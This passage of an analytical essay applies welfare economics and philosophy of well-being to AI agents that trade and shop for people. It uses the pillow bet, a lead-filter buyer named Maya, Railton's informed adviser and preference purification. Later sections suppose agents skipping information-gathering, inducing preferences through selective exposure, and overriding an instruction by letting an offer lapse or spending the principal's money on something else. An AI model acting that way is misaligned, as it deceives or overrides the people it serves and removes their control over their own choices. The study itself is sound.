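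Mongin imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbor, paid for by an international organization. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and businesses that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Everybody wants the bridge, but one group or the other will be disappointed. Mongin thinks the organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

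The general pattern is easy to state. Option *a* leads to outcome *c* if some event *E* happens and to outcome *c*′ if it doesn't, and option *b* does the reverse. A person with probability *P*(*E*) and utility *U* prefers *a* whenever

[2*P*(*E*) − 1] × [*U*(*c*) − *U*(*c*′)] > 0.

Two people can disagree about everything relevant and still both prefer *a*. One prefers it because she expects *E* and likes *c* better, which makes both brackets positive. The other prefers it because he doesn't expect *E* and likes *c*′ better, which makes both brackets negative.

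Mongin argues that an observer needs a reason to endorse what people prefer, and that their preferring it isn't one. The observer has to rely on their reasons, which conflict, so their agreement doesn't commit the observer to either approving or opposing the bridge. Someone who thinks that choices deserve respect in themselves will reject the claim that a preference is no reason, but respecting the pillow bet wouldn't make it profitable.

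*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) contrasts a trade based on different tastes with a bet based on different beliefs. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. An apple is worth two bananas to Alice, and a banana is worth two apples to Bob, so she gives him her banana for his apple and both are better off. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't, so each expects to end up with $1.33 on average. The same equations describe both trades, but only the bet requires at least one side to be wrong about the facts.

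### Two tests

Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter standard than the Pareto principle. Let *g* be what people have without a trade and *f* what they have with it, in each possible state of the world *s*. Person *i* has utility *u*ᵢ and gives each state a probability *p*ᵢ(*s*). Then *f* No-Betting Pareto dominates *g* if, for everyone whom the trade affects,

Σ *p*ᵢ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*ᵢ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)),

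and there is a single set of probabilities *p*₀ such that, again for all of them,

Σ *p*₀(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*₀(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)).

In words, everyone involved wants the trade, and there is some belief they could all share and still want to trade, even if none of them actually holds that belief.

The pillow bet fails this test because Stiglitz gains on average only if the chance of a natural filling is above 62.5%, and Wilson only if it is below 37.5%. Other pure bets fail too. If a deal only moves money around, the parties' average gains under any shared belief add up to zero at most, so they can't all be positive. People who dislike risk and faced no risk before the deal therefore can't all benefit.

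Many risky deals pass, however. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) describes Agnes, who is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own $1 million on it. Barry puts the chance at only 30%, but he provides the money in return for half the profit. He would gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the investment is worthwhile to him on average if the chance of success is above about 18%. Agnes benefits at any chance above zero, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on any chance above about 18%.

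Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in a fuller paper with the same title as their earlier work, propose a different test. They treat every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable:

Πₕ = *h*₁Π₁ + … + *h*ₙΠₙ,

where Πᵢ is person *i*'s belief, no weight *h*ᵢ is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Outcome *x* is belief-neutral superior to outcome *y* if

*E*ₕ[Σ λᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*)] ≥ *E*ₕ[Σ λᵢ*u*ᵢ(*y*)] for every Πₕ,

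with a strict inequality for at least one. Here *E*ₕ is the average according to Πₕ, and λᵢ is the importance we give to person *i*'s welfare. If we count everyone equally and measure welfare in dollars, we only have to ask whether the total expected gain has the same sign under every reasonable belief. For the pillow bet the total is always −$50, so not betting is superior.

Another version avoids adding up different people's welfare. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is belief-neutral efficient if no reasonable belief allows such an alternative. Under Stiglitz's belief, he gains $55 on average from the bet and Wilson loses $105. If Wilson instead paid him $55 and they left the pillow alone, Stiglitz would do as well and Wilson would be $50 better off. A suitable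 payment also exists for every other weighted average of their beliefs, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

A bet that fails the No-Betting test doesn't count as an improvement over not betting, but not betting doesn't count as an improvement over the bet either, because both parties would rather bet. The belief-neutral test can show that Wilson and Stiglitz should have left the pillow alone, but it is often inconclusive. Suppose Wilson had been 90% sure that the pillow contained poison, and that getting rid of a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society, with no replacement to pay for. Society would then lose $35 on average from the bet according to Stiglitz's belief and gain $85 according to Wilson's. In such cases Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening.

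### Maya and the seller

Maya's purchase passes the No-Betting test. The seller gains $60 whatever is in her pipes, so both would want the deal if they shared any belief above her break-even point of 60%, such as Maya's own 90%. The test doesn't require the shared belief to match the evidence, which points to 5%.

For the belief-neutral test, we need the total surplus, which is the filter's value to Maya minus the seller's minimum of $80. If *q* is the chance of lead, this comes to

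$20 + $200 × *q* − $80 = $200 × *q* − $60,

which is positive only when *q* is above 30%.

| Chance of lead | Maya's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$60 | +$60 | +$120 |
| 50% | −$20 | +$60 | +$40 |
| 30% | −$60 | +$60 | $0 |
| 5% | −$110 | +$60 | −$50 |

If the seller believes the chance is 5%, the reasonable beliefs run from 5% to 90%. The total is negative at 5% and positive at 90%, so there is no verdict. If the seller is as worried about lead as Maya is, every reasonable belief is 90% and the purchase counts as superior to no purchase, which is a worse result than no verdict.

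Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss mistakes that everyone in a deal shares. They would let an observer with other information add to the set of reasonable beliefs, but adding 5% would only change the result from approval to no verdict. To show that the deal loses $50, we have to use the 5% figure alone, which makes the weighted averages irrelevant. The 2012 presentation states more bluntly that the criterion does not apply to an individual's irrational behavior "against nature". When Stiglitz and Wilson bet, each expects to gain and believes the other will lose. Maya is in effect betting on her pipes, which doesn't require anyone to take the other side.

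A purchase can also pass the No-Betting test for reasons unrelated to whether the buyer is mistaken. Gayer and colleagues imagine someone who pays $100 for a ring because he thinks it will let him see the future. The seller thinks it is useless and would keep it if she agreed with him. If seeing the future would be worth as much to her as to him, no shared belief would make both of them want the sale, so it fails the test. Maya's purchase passes because her seller has no use for the filter whichever of them is right, though Maya's mistake may be just as bad as the ring buyer's.

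Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, Unanimity Pareto dominance, which requires every party to gain according to every party's belief:

Σ *p*ₖ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*ₖ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)) for every *i* and *k*.

The test reflects the idea that people should trade in good faith. If you are confident in a belief that implies the other side will lose, you ought to warn them. Maya's purchase fails the test if the seller believes the chance of lead is 5%, but passes if the seller is as frightened as she is. So the test can detect her mistake only when the seller doesn't share it.

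The test can also reject good deals. In another of their examples, Ada wants to spend three years working 16 hours a day on a start-up that she is 90% sure will succeed. Babbage puts the chance at 30%, which is high enough for him to invest but, he thinks, too low to justify her work. The deal fails the test because Ada would be worse off by Babbage's estimate, even though she may well know more about her product than he does.

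The belief-neutral test can detect mistakes like Maya's if enough people make them and agree on the overall risk. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who know the accident rate but each think that accidents happen to other people. In such cases they count a belief as reasonable only if it fits the rate that everyone accepts. Now suppose a thousand households agree that 50 of them have lead in their water, but each is 90% sure that it is one of the 50. If they all buy filters from sellers like Maya's, the total surplus is

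1,000 × ($20 − $80) + 50 × $200 = −$50,000

under every reasonable belief. Nobody has to test a single tap to know that the purchases lose money overall. Without an agreed figure of this kind, the No-Betting and belief-neutral tests are good at identifying bets but generally miss a mistake that one party makes about her own situation.

### Should disagreement count against a deal?

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to A Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why anyone should stop two adults from betting if they know that they disagree and nobody else gets hurt. This is a good argument against banning the pillow bet, but we can allow the bet without counting $110 as a welfare gain. For measuring gains, only whether to count the $110 matters.

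Duffie also doubts that we should treat beliefs differently from tastes, since both are personal. Gayer and colleagues reply that people give each other evidence about whether a food is healthy, but don't argue that someone ought to like carrots more than broccoli. They add that tastes still matter once we know how things turned out, while the earlier probabilities have been replaced or no longer mean anything. The second reply seems better to me, because after someone has cut the pillow open, how well off Stiglitz is depends on what he values and what he has, no longer on how sure he was.

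Duffie's point that trades don't reveal why people make them is harder to answer. Someone who buys a contract that pays out when oil is expensive may expect the price to rise, or may run a delivery company and want insurance. Ann thinks the chance of expensive oil is two-thirds. She makes the same choices as someone who agrees with Bill that it is one-third but values a dollar four times as much when oil is expensive as when it isn't. A regulator who sees only Ann's trades can't tell which of these two people she is. The test Gilboa and colleagues propose doesn't require knowing people's beliefs, but it does require knowing how much money matters to each person in each state. They suggest that regulators could specify this for institutions such as pension funds. Someone would have to ask individuals directly.

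People may also disagree because they have different information. Duffie cites a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey that two traders won't trade if both know that they differ only in their information, because each would take the other's willingness as a sign that the deal was a bad one. But real traders often have several motives. Those who profit from information also have a reason to gather it, and gathering it makes prices more accurate.

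Private information can also make an average of people's beliefs badly wrong. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white. An observer asks each person for the chance that the two of them drew an even number of white balls (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the other person must have drawn one too for the number to be even. If both say 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even, but every weighted average of their answers is still 10%. The two people would also have worked out that the number was even if they had heard each other's answers.

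Gilboa and colleagues don't require the shared belief to be a weighted average of the two sides' beliefs, because when two people disagree, both may be wrong. But allowing any belief makes the No-Betting test easier to pass. As they admit, we could add a far-fetched state in which the trade brings everyone eternal bliss, and a shared belief in that state would then justify almost any trade.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, raise a problem for any rule that blocks some of these trades. They require a regulator to approve every mutually desired trade between people with the same beliefs, to keep approving such trades when they take place side by side, and to approve each of two unrelated trades alone if it approves them together. They prove that only a regulator that approves everything meets all three requirements.

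Two people who need insurance now join Ann and Bill. Cai will have $2 if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, and Djal will have the reverse. Cai shares Ann's belief and Djal shares Bill's. The regulator has to let Ann insure Cai and Bill insure Djal, and has to allow both deals together. But this leaves all four with the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. The regulator has now approved that result, so it must also approve the bet between Ann and Bill when Cai and Djal aren't there.

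We can reasonably reject this last step. The combined deal is worth approving because Cai and Djal badly need insurance, and their gain could outweigh a loss to the other pair. The bet on its own doesn't include that gain, so approving the combined deal doesn't commit us to approving the bet.

### Agents that trade for people who disagree

These papers study people and financial institutions, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. The most obvious implication is that cheap trading makes smaller disagreements worth betting on. If two people are each 51% sure of winning an even $100 bet, each expects to gain $2. They won't bother if arranging the bet costs them $5 each, but they might if their agents can do it for 10 cents each. After a thousand such bets on different questions, their expected gains would add up to $3,800, but together they would have lost $200 in trading costs.

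Bets can do harm even when they cost nothing to arrange, because they add risk. Suppose two people have $100 each and their welfare is the square root of their wealth, so each starts with a welfare of 10. They each bet $96. The winner ends up with $196 and a welfare of 14, and the loser with $4 and a welfare of 2, so their total welfare falls from 20 to 16 whoever wins. Both would take the bet if each were 90% sure of winning.

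Duffie's argument from consent is also weaker when agents do the trading. It concerns people who know they are trading only because they disagree, as Stiglitz and Wilson did. A principal who tells her agent to buy a contract below a certain price may never learn that the seller's principal believes the opposite. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. An agent following a precise instruction isn't quite in that position, but one that chooses which contracts to buy comes close.

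One company's agents may also represent both sides of a deal. Gayer and colleagues say they would be troubled by a financial intermediary that could balance its books only if its clients held different beliefs, and so told one client that a stock was sure to rise and another that it was sure to fall. An AI model that deferred to each principal's view of the facts could do the same without anyone planning it.

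Checking trades one at a time may not be enough to prevent such bets. Gayer and colleagues give an example in which two people make two trades in a row. A shared belief of between 33% and 40% would justify the first trade, and one of between 60% and 67% would justify the second, but no shared belief would justify the two combined. Trades that are each justified in this way can't add up to a pure bet if the parties start without risk and the trades only move existing money between them. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that an onlooker can learn enough about the parties' disagreement from a trade that fails their test to design a further bet that both would accept, and to keep a fee. They imagine automated bookies doing this but don't think their proof amounts to a practical method.

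Agents could also prevent bets by sharing what they know. If Stiglitz and Wilson had sent agents, the agents might have found the manufacturer's description of the pillow and saved $50. But each man expected to make $55 from the bet and nothing from settling the question first. An agent rewarded for its principal's expected gain would therefore have had a reason not to look for the description.

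## What the principal would want on reflection

Reading the manufacturer's description of the pillow would have been enough to stop Stiglitz and Wilson from betting, without either of them rethinking what he wanted from life. Some mistakes involve more than a missing fact, and philosophers and economists often propose judging people's choices by what they would want "on reflection". The phrase can mean correcting a person's facts, correcting her reasoning, or having her reconsider her values.

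### Facts, reasoning and values

Maya only needs her facts corrected, since at a 5% chance of lead she would rather keep her $140.

Maya could also have reached her false belief with all the facts in front of her. Suppose that 10 of the 1,720 homes in her town have lead in their water, and that a test strip gives the right answer 90% of the time. Her strip shows lead, so she concludes that she is 90% likely to have it. But if every home used a strip, 9 of the 10 homes with lead would test positive, and so would 171 of the 1,710 homes without it. Only 9 of the 180 positive results, or 5%, would be correct. Her agent could save her from a bad purchase by doing this arithmetic, without telling her anything new about her water.

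Another buyer might accept the 5% figure and reason perfectly well, but dread lead much more than Maya does. Maya would pay an extra $200 for a filter if she knew there was lead in her water, and this buyer would pay an extra $3,000. The filter is therefore worth $20 + 0.05 × $3,000 = $170 to her, so she gains $30 by paying $140. If she thought about the other risks she takes every day, she might decide that her dread of lead was excessive or, equally, that she had been too relaxed about the other risks. The facts don't settle which, and an agent that told her she was making a mistake would only be giving its own opinion of how much she should fear lead.

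A principal's values can be hard to separate from her factual beliefs. Suppose a nervous flyer can buy a $40 charm that has no effect on the plane. She values the protection she believes it gives at $30 and the calm she feels wearing it at $60. If we take away the imagined protection but keep the calm, she gains $20. But if she learned that the charm was useless, it would no longer calm her and she would pay nothing for it, so her corrected surplus is −$40. Both figures account for the charm's having no effect on the plane, but the $20 gain assumes that she still believes in it.

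If nobody is going to tell her that the charm has no power, the $20 seems the better measure of how the purchase affects her, unless she would hate for her calm to depend on a false belief. For another buyer, the charm may be part of a faith she shares with her family, and she may value believing in its power. In that case, correcting her beliefs would also change her values, so we would have to imagine her without something she cares about to work out what she would want if she knew the facts.

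### Railton's adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests judging what is good for a person by what a fully informed version of him would want for him as he actually is. This version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to reach his ends. On Railton's account, something is good for the actual person, A, if A+ would want A to want or pursue it, supposing A+ were in A's actual position. Railton sums this up as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

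In Railton's example, Lonnie is traveling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. After weighing all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the fluids.

Railton asks what A+ would advise because what A+ wants for himself could be quite different. A+ knows everything, so he doesn't want to learn more, but he may well want A to learn. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an informed self who has tasted many good wines and now wants expensive ones. His actual self has a less developed palate and wouldn't enjoy them enough to justify the price. Similarly, a fully informed version of the nervous flyer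 would have no use for the charm, since it couldn't calm her, but she might still want her actual self to have it.

On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him. The same facts explain why his adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would recommend them, but the adviser's approval doesn't make them good. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist would give the right probability that a sample decays at a certain rate, but that probability is right because of the laws of physics, not because the physicist believes it. If so, Maya's agent can look for the facts that an all-knowing Maya would rely on, without having to simulate her.

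Someone who thinks that a person's own desires determine what is good for her needs a reason to improve those desires first, and the philosopher David Enoch doubts that there is one. We repair a slow watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, we would have no such reason. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that we want the person's desires to respond to what an option is really like. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may still benefit from eating it if she would love the taste. Similarly, people at a careful ice-cream tasting clean their palates between flavors, although nobody has decided in advance which flavor should win. Sobel's reply seems to justify correcting someone's factual beliefs but not revising her values, because a taster with a clean palate still judges by her own tastes.

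Shemmer thinks Railton hasn't explained how the adviser gets from her own wishes to good advice. If she wants leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, she may just perversely want her actual self to suffer. Stipulating that she is benevolent wouldn't help, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was meant to explain.

Shemmer instead requires that the adviser have good reasons for her advice, and that someone whom the actual person reasonably trusts could see why it makes sense. Suppose the adviser goes through a religious conversion that her information permits but doesn't require. She may want her actual self to convert too, but her actual self has been given no reason to. Shemmer argues that even with these requirements, the account doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being. They are still sensible requirements for an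 AI agent, which should be able to give its principal a better reason than "a wiser version of you would agree."

### Can the adviser speak for her?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of a bird's-eye view of our possible lives that includes every point of view we would have while living them. Both Rosati and Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argue that nobody could have such a view. To know what an event would be like in each life, a fully informed adviser would have to experience it as the person living that life would. But some of these points of view conflict, so the adviser would have to give up one to take on another.

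Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who chooses between these lives is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas eating one flavor of ice cream doesn't change which flavors you like. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

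Sobel adds, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations we remove from the adviser "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone who can no longer picture her grandmother's face might treasure her only photograph of her for that reason. An adviser with a perfect memory could know that the photograph mattered to her, but might not appreciate how much.

If the adviser lived one life at a time and compared them from memory, her judgment could depend on the order. Someone who lived the sympathetic life second would look back on her obtuse years with embarrassment, but if she had lived the sympathetic life first, she might have looked back on it with impatience. Railton hopes to reach full information through a series of small changes in belief, and admits that this works only if the order doesn't matter in the end.

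A better reply is that few choices require anyone to compare whole lives. As Norlin points out, Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the person's options. They might not apply to an account based on what the person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. To advise Maya, an agent needs to know about her pipes, the price, and what safe water is worth to her. The objection is more serious for an agent helping someone decide whether to have children or enter a monastery.

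Rosati also argues that the adviser may have changed too much for her wishes to matter to the actual person. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, her adviser needs empathy that the woman lacks. The adviser may then want her to be gentler, but she may not care what this more empathetic version of her wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because a chocolate-obsessed version of her would.

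Railton can easily deal with the pie, because the adviser knows her actual self hates chocolate and will recommend something else. The blunt woman's case is harder, because her adviser's new concern for the friends could affect the advice itself. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the blunt woman would like to be a good friend, the adviser is telling her how to become someone she already wants to be. Rosati similarly allows that an informed self can have authority for us if she speaks to the concerns that made us want her advice. If the woman has no such ideal, we can still say that being gentler would be good for her friends, without claiming it would be good for her.

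Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) begins with cases in which better information seems plainly to improve a desire. A thirsty person no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it after learning that he is the defense attorney, not the accused. These cases make theories like Railton's attractive, but each involves only one new fact. As an adviser learns more, her motives may become less like those of the person she is advising.

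The poison case avoids this problem because the thirsty person already wants to live and needs only one more fact. So it seems best to add only information that bears on the choice, and to stop before it gives the person new concerns. This isn't a complete theory of what is good for people, but it is enough for most purchases.

### Purified preferences

Economists have a similar problem when someone's choices conflict. Many behavioral economists try to work out what she would have chosen without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control, and measure her welfare by those choices. Critics call this preference purification.

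The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden wrote the best-known critique, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If several companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, we can safely assume that a customer would prefer to pay less. But that assumption relies on an objective ranking of the tariffs by price, and most choices have no comparable ranking.

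In one experiment, the median value placed on a coffee mug was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among students who had been given the mug and were asked what they would sell it for. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show which valuation is wrong. If a shopper has the same inconsistent valuations and her agent buys the mug for $5, she gains $2.12 by the higher valuation and loses $1.88 by the lower one.

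The critics argue that expecting correct reasoning to resolve such conflicts means treating people as if each were a rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Psychologists can explain why people pay more attention to a loss than to a gain without assuming that any particular amount of attention is correct. Even flawless reasoning might not produce a single ranking of a mug and $5.

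Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's purified preference without assuming an inner agent. In one example, Joe takes cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed, but might otherwise have taken fruit. He generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

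The rejoinder *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds to Joe's story. Joe also cares about life's small pleasures, and thinks there is a place for spontaneity as well as for sticking to resolutions. In the cafeteria he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. In front of the mirror, he isn't hungry, he is thinking about his waistline, and he wishes he had taken the fruit. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted that while eating the fruit. We could ask Joe which of these moods represents his true self, but his answer may also depend on whether he is in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror.

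This argument is persuasive about Joe, who isn't missing any facts. But it gives us no reason to doubt the correction to Maya's belief, because if she knew about her pipes, she wouldn't want the filter in any mood.

A later defence of purification does without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences to fit together, however she came to have them. For example, if she intends to reach some end and believes that a certain step is necessary and up to her, she should intend to take that step. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes met every requirement of this kind but were otherwise as close as possible to her actual attitudes. In Hausman's version of the story, Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit. His intention to eat cake doesn't fit, and replacing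 it makes him consistent. A friend could point out the inconsistency to him, so we don't have to assume a hidden capacity for perfect reasoning.

This avoids the psychological objection, but Joe could become consistent in other ways. He could drop the belief that one slice of cake threatens his health, which is probably false, or decide to be healthy most of the time. If these changes are equally small, he has no single purified preference. Someone who regards preferences only as evidence of welfare can then look for other evidence, but for Joe that would bring back the question of how to weigh a small pleasure against a little health.

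Structural rationality also doesn't help with false beliefs. Maya's attitudes are consistent with each other: she thinks her water probably contains lead, wants safe water and intends to buy a filter. We have to check her belief about lead against the facts to find out what she would prefer on reflection.

Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) raises a dilemma for purification in general. If purified preferences are actual states of mind, then people who choose inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgment. That is hard to believe of the many people who reverse their choices between lotteries. If purified preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. A person might have no wish to read if she already knew everything in the library, but we can't infer from that whether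 reading would be good for her as she is.

Thoma's solution is to start from the person's ends and correct only mistakes about the means to them. An agent following this approach would correct Maya's facts and, if necessary, her arithmetic, but would not try to change the values of the buyer who dreads lead. When a person's choices still conflict after these corrections, economists can accept that there is no answer, as Bernheim and Rangel do.

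### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden's approach is more radical because it doesn't rank outcomes by how well they satisfy anyone's preferences. On his opportunity criterion, as Thoma describes it, a person's welfare increases whenever she keeps all the options she had and gets at least one more. Sugden thinks economists should address their recommendations to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner, and each citizen can see that having more options serves her interests, whatever she turns out to want. By this criterion, Joe is better off if a cafeteria that only sold cake adds fruit, and nobody has to decide which of his conflicting preferences should count.

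Suppose Maya has set aside $200. When her agent finds the filter for $140, she can have either $200 or the filter and $60. This gives her more opportunity, whether or not there is lead in her water. If the agent then buys the filter and the seller gives no refunds, she can have only the filter and $60. Neither this set of options nor the one she started with contains the other, so the criterion doesn't rank the deal against no deal. If returns are free, she still has both options and is better off than with no deal. If returns carry a $5 fee, she can get back to $195 but not to $200, so the criterion again doesn't rank the two.

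Someone could fairly object that being able to delegate a purchase is itself an opportunity, and that Maya chose to use it. This suggests that the criterion is better suited to judging a shopping service than a particular deal. A service that lets people choose between approving each purchase and leaving everything to the agent offers more opportunity than one that allows only full delegation. Neither provider has to know what its customers would want on reflection.

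One weakness of the criterion is that it counts useless options. If Maya's agent finds fifty more filters, her opportunities increase, though all but one or two may waste her time. Bansal and colleagues found that longer lists of search results lowered welfare even when AI models did the choosing. The most useful thing her agent could do for her is tell her about the letter from the water company, but on a simple reading the criterion doesn't count this as a gain, because the letter doesn't change what she can buy.

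Thoma doesn't think the case against purification forces us to go this far. If a person's choices are consistent once we correct her mistakes about means, we can still say that one outcome is better for her than another. Sugden's approach is most attractive in cases like Joe's, where the choices remain inconsistent after that correction.

### Finding a preference or creating one

Even if a principal has a definite reflective preference, her agent has to find out what it is, and trying to find out may change it. Railton pointed out that giving someone the information she needs to correct her desires can disturb the desires we are trying to measure, and that merely asking her to reflect on them can do the same.

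Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think people partly construct their preferences through their dealings with other people and with technology, so an agent that asks what someone wants is already influencing her. They think designers of AI systems should treat this as a central problem. They cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. An agent that interviews its principal also has to choose how to word its questions.

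Collecting facts isn't always enough for an agent to work out what its principal would want on reflection. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. We can't tell from facts about the festival whether it would be good for him, because that depends on whether he likes music. His present tastes aren't a reliable guide either, since some people fall in love with music the first time they hear it. If David's agent suggested that he go and he came back a music lover, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had discovered a preference or created one.

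A rough test would be to have different agents help similar people think through the same question, raising the considerations in different orders. If people mostly reached the same conclusion whichever agent they had, that would be some evidence that the agents were finding preferences rather than creating them. Joe would probably fail this test, since he would want cake or fruit depending on whether the agent had mentioned his waistline last. But agreement wouldn't prove much if the agents ran on similar models and all pushed people in the same direction.

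Kanwal and Tran propose limits on an agent's influence that don't depend on knowing exactly what a person would want on reflection. One of them, epistemic integrity, covers the factual beliefs behind her preferences. For each such belief *b*,

*E*[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ).

Here error(*b*ₜ) is how far the belief is from the evidence at time *t*, and *E* is the average over possible outcomes. So the agent shouldn't do anything that can be expected to make her factual errors worse. The rule doesn't apply to moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran want agents to apply it cautiously where evidence is thin.

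If we measure error in percentage points, Maya's belief about lead is off by 85. An agent that showed her frightening stories until she was 95% sure would raise the error to 90 and break the rule. The rule also forbids an agent from saving Maya's money by convincing her that filters cause cancer, because that would replace one error with another. But an agent that bought the filter without comment would leave her error at 85 and comply. Kanwal and Tran say a system may help reduce errors where there is reliable evidence, but their constraint doesn't require it to. It is a minimum standard, and most people would want more from an agent that had read the letter about the pipes. Under the same rule, an agent could sell the nervous flyer her charm but couldn't invent stories about crashes the charm had prevented.

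An agent can also change what someone wants without telling her anything false. Suppose an agent spends a year showing a shopper handsome watches, all accurately described. At the start she would have paid $50 for one, and by the end she would pay $150. The agent then buys her a watch for $120. She loses $70 according to her earlier preference and gains $30 according to her later one.

Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, reflective endorsement, limits how much a person may object in hindsight to what has happened. The watch passes easily, because the shopper looks back with the taste that the agent gave her. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast an agent may shift someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. If the shopper would have come to value the watch at $60 under the baseline, the agent has shifted her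 valuation by $90. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large a shift is acceptable and what the baseline should be. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, since we expect education to change what people want.

Under a stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to Carroll and colleagues, an agent could do only what is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. That would rule out the watch, since the shopper's earlier self would rather have had the $120. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it. The rule could, for example, stop an agent from ever suggesting music to someone who didn't already like it.

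Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced isn't equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment, which a person endorses on reflection and can still revise. A preference isn't suspect merely because it came from outside, since parents, teachers and friends gave us many of the tastes we are happiest to have. Ruan's conditions for agency are a more helpful test. A person should have meaningful options, understand the consequences that matter, and be able to refuse, leave and change her aims. Ruan warns that an agent can pursue someone's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it.

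For the watch buyer, this means asking whether her agent still showed her other ways to spend $120, whether she knew about any commission it earned, and whether she could easily have switched to a different agent. It also helps to know how she would react to learning what the agent had been doing. A shopper may well want her money back if she learns that her agent set out to make her love watches, whereas a student would probably be grateful to learn that her teacher set out to make her love Bach.

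## Overriding an instruction for the principal's own good

Suppose Maya's agent has read the water company's letter and concluded that, on the evidence, buying the filter for $140 would leave her $110 worse off. That conclusion about her welfare doesn't settle whether the agent may refuse her instruction to buy it. Maya's sister could reach the same conclusion from the same letter, but that wouldn't entitle her to take Maya's bank card.

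An agent overrides an instruction when it acts against it without the principal's consent. Maya's agent would do this if it quietly let the seller's offer lapse, or if it spent $15 of her money on a test kit instead. An agent that tells her it won't buy the filter interferes with her much less, because she can still buy it herself.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Overriding Maya for her own good would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, in order to benefit her. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's well-known definition, which requires that the reasons for interfering concern only the good of the person interfered with. An agent that blocked the purchase because its developer sells a rival filter wouldn't be acting paternalistically, even if it told Maya the block was for her own good.

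In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. Panic or a mistake about the facts can make a choice less than voluntary. Hard paternalists think interference is sometimes justified even when a competent adult knows exactly what she is doing.

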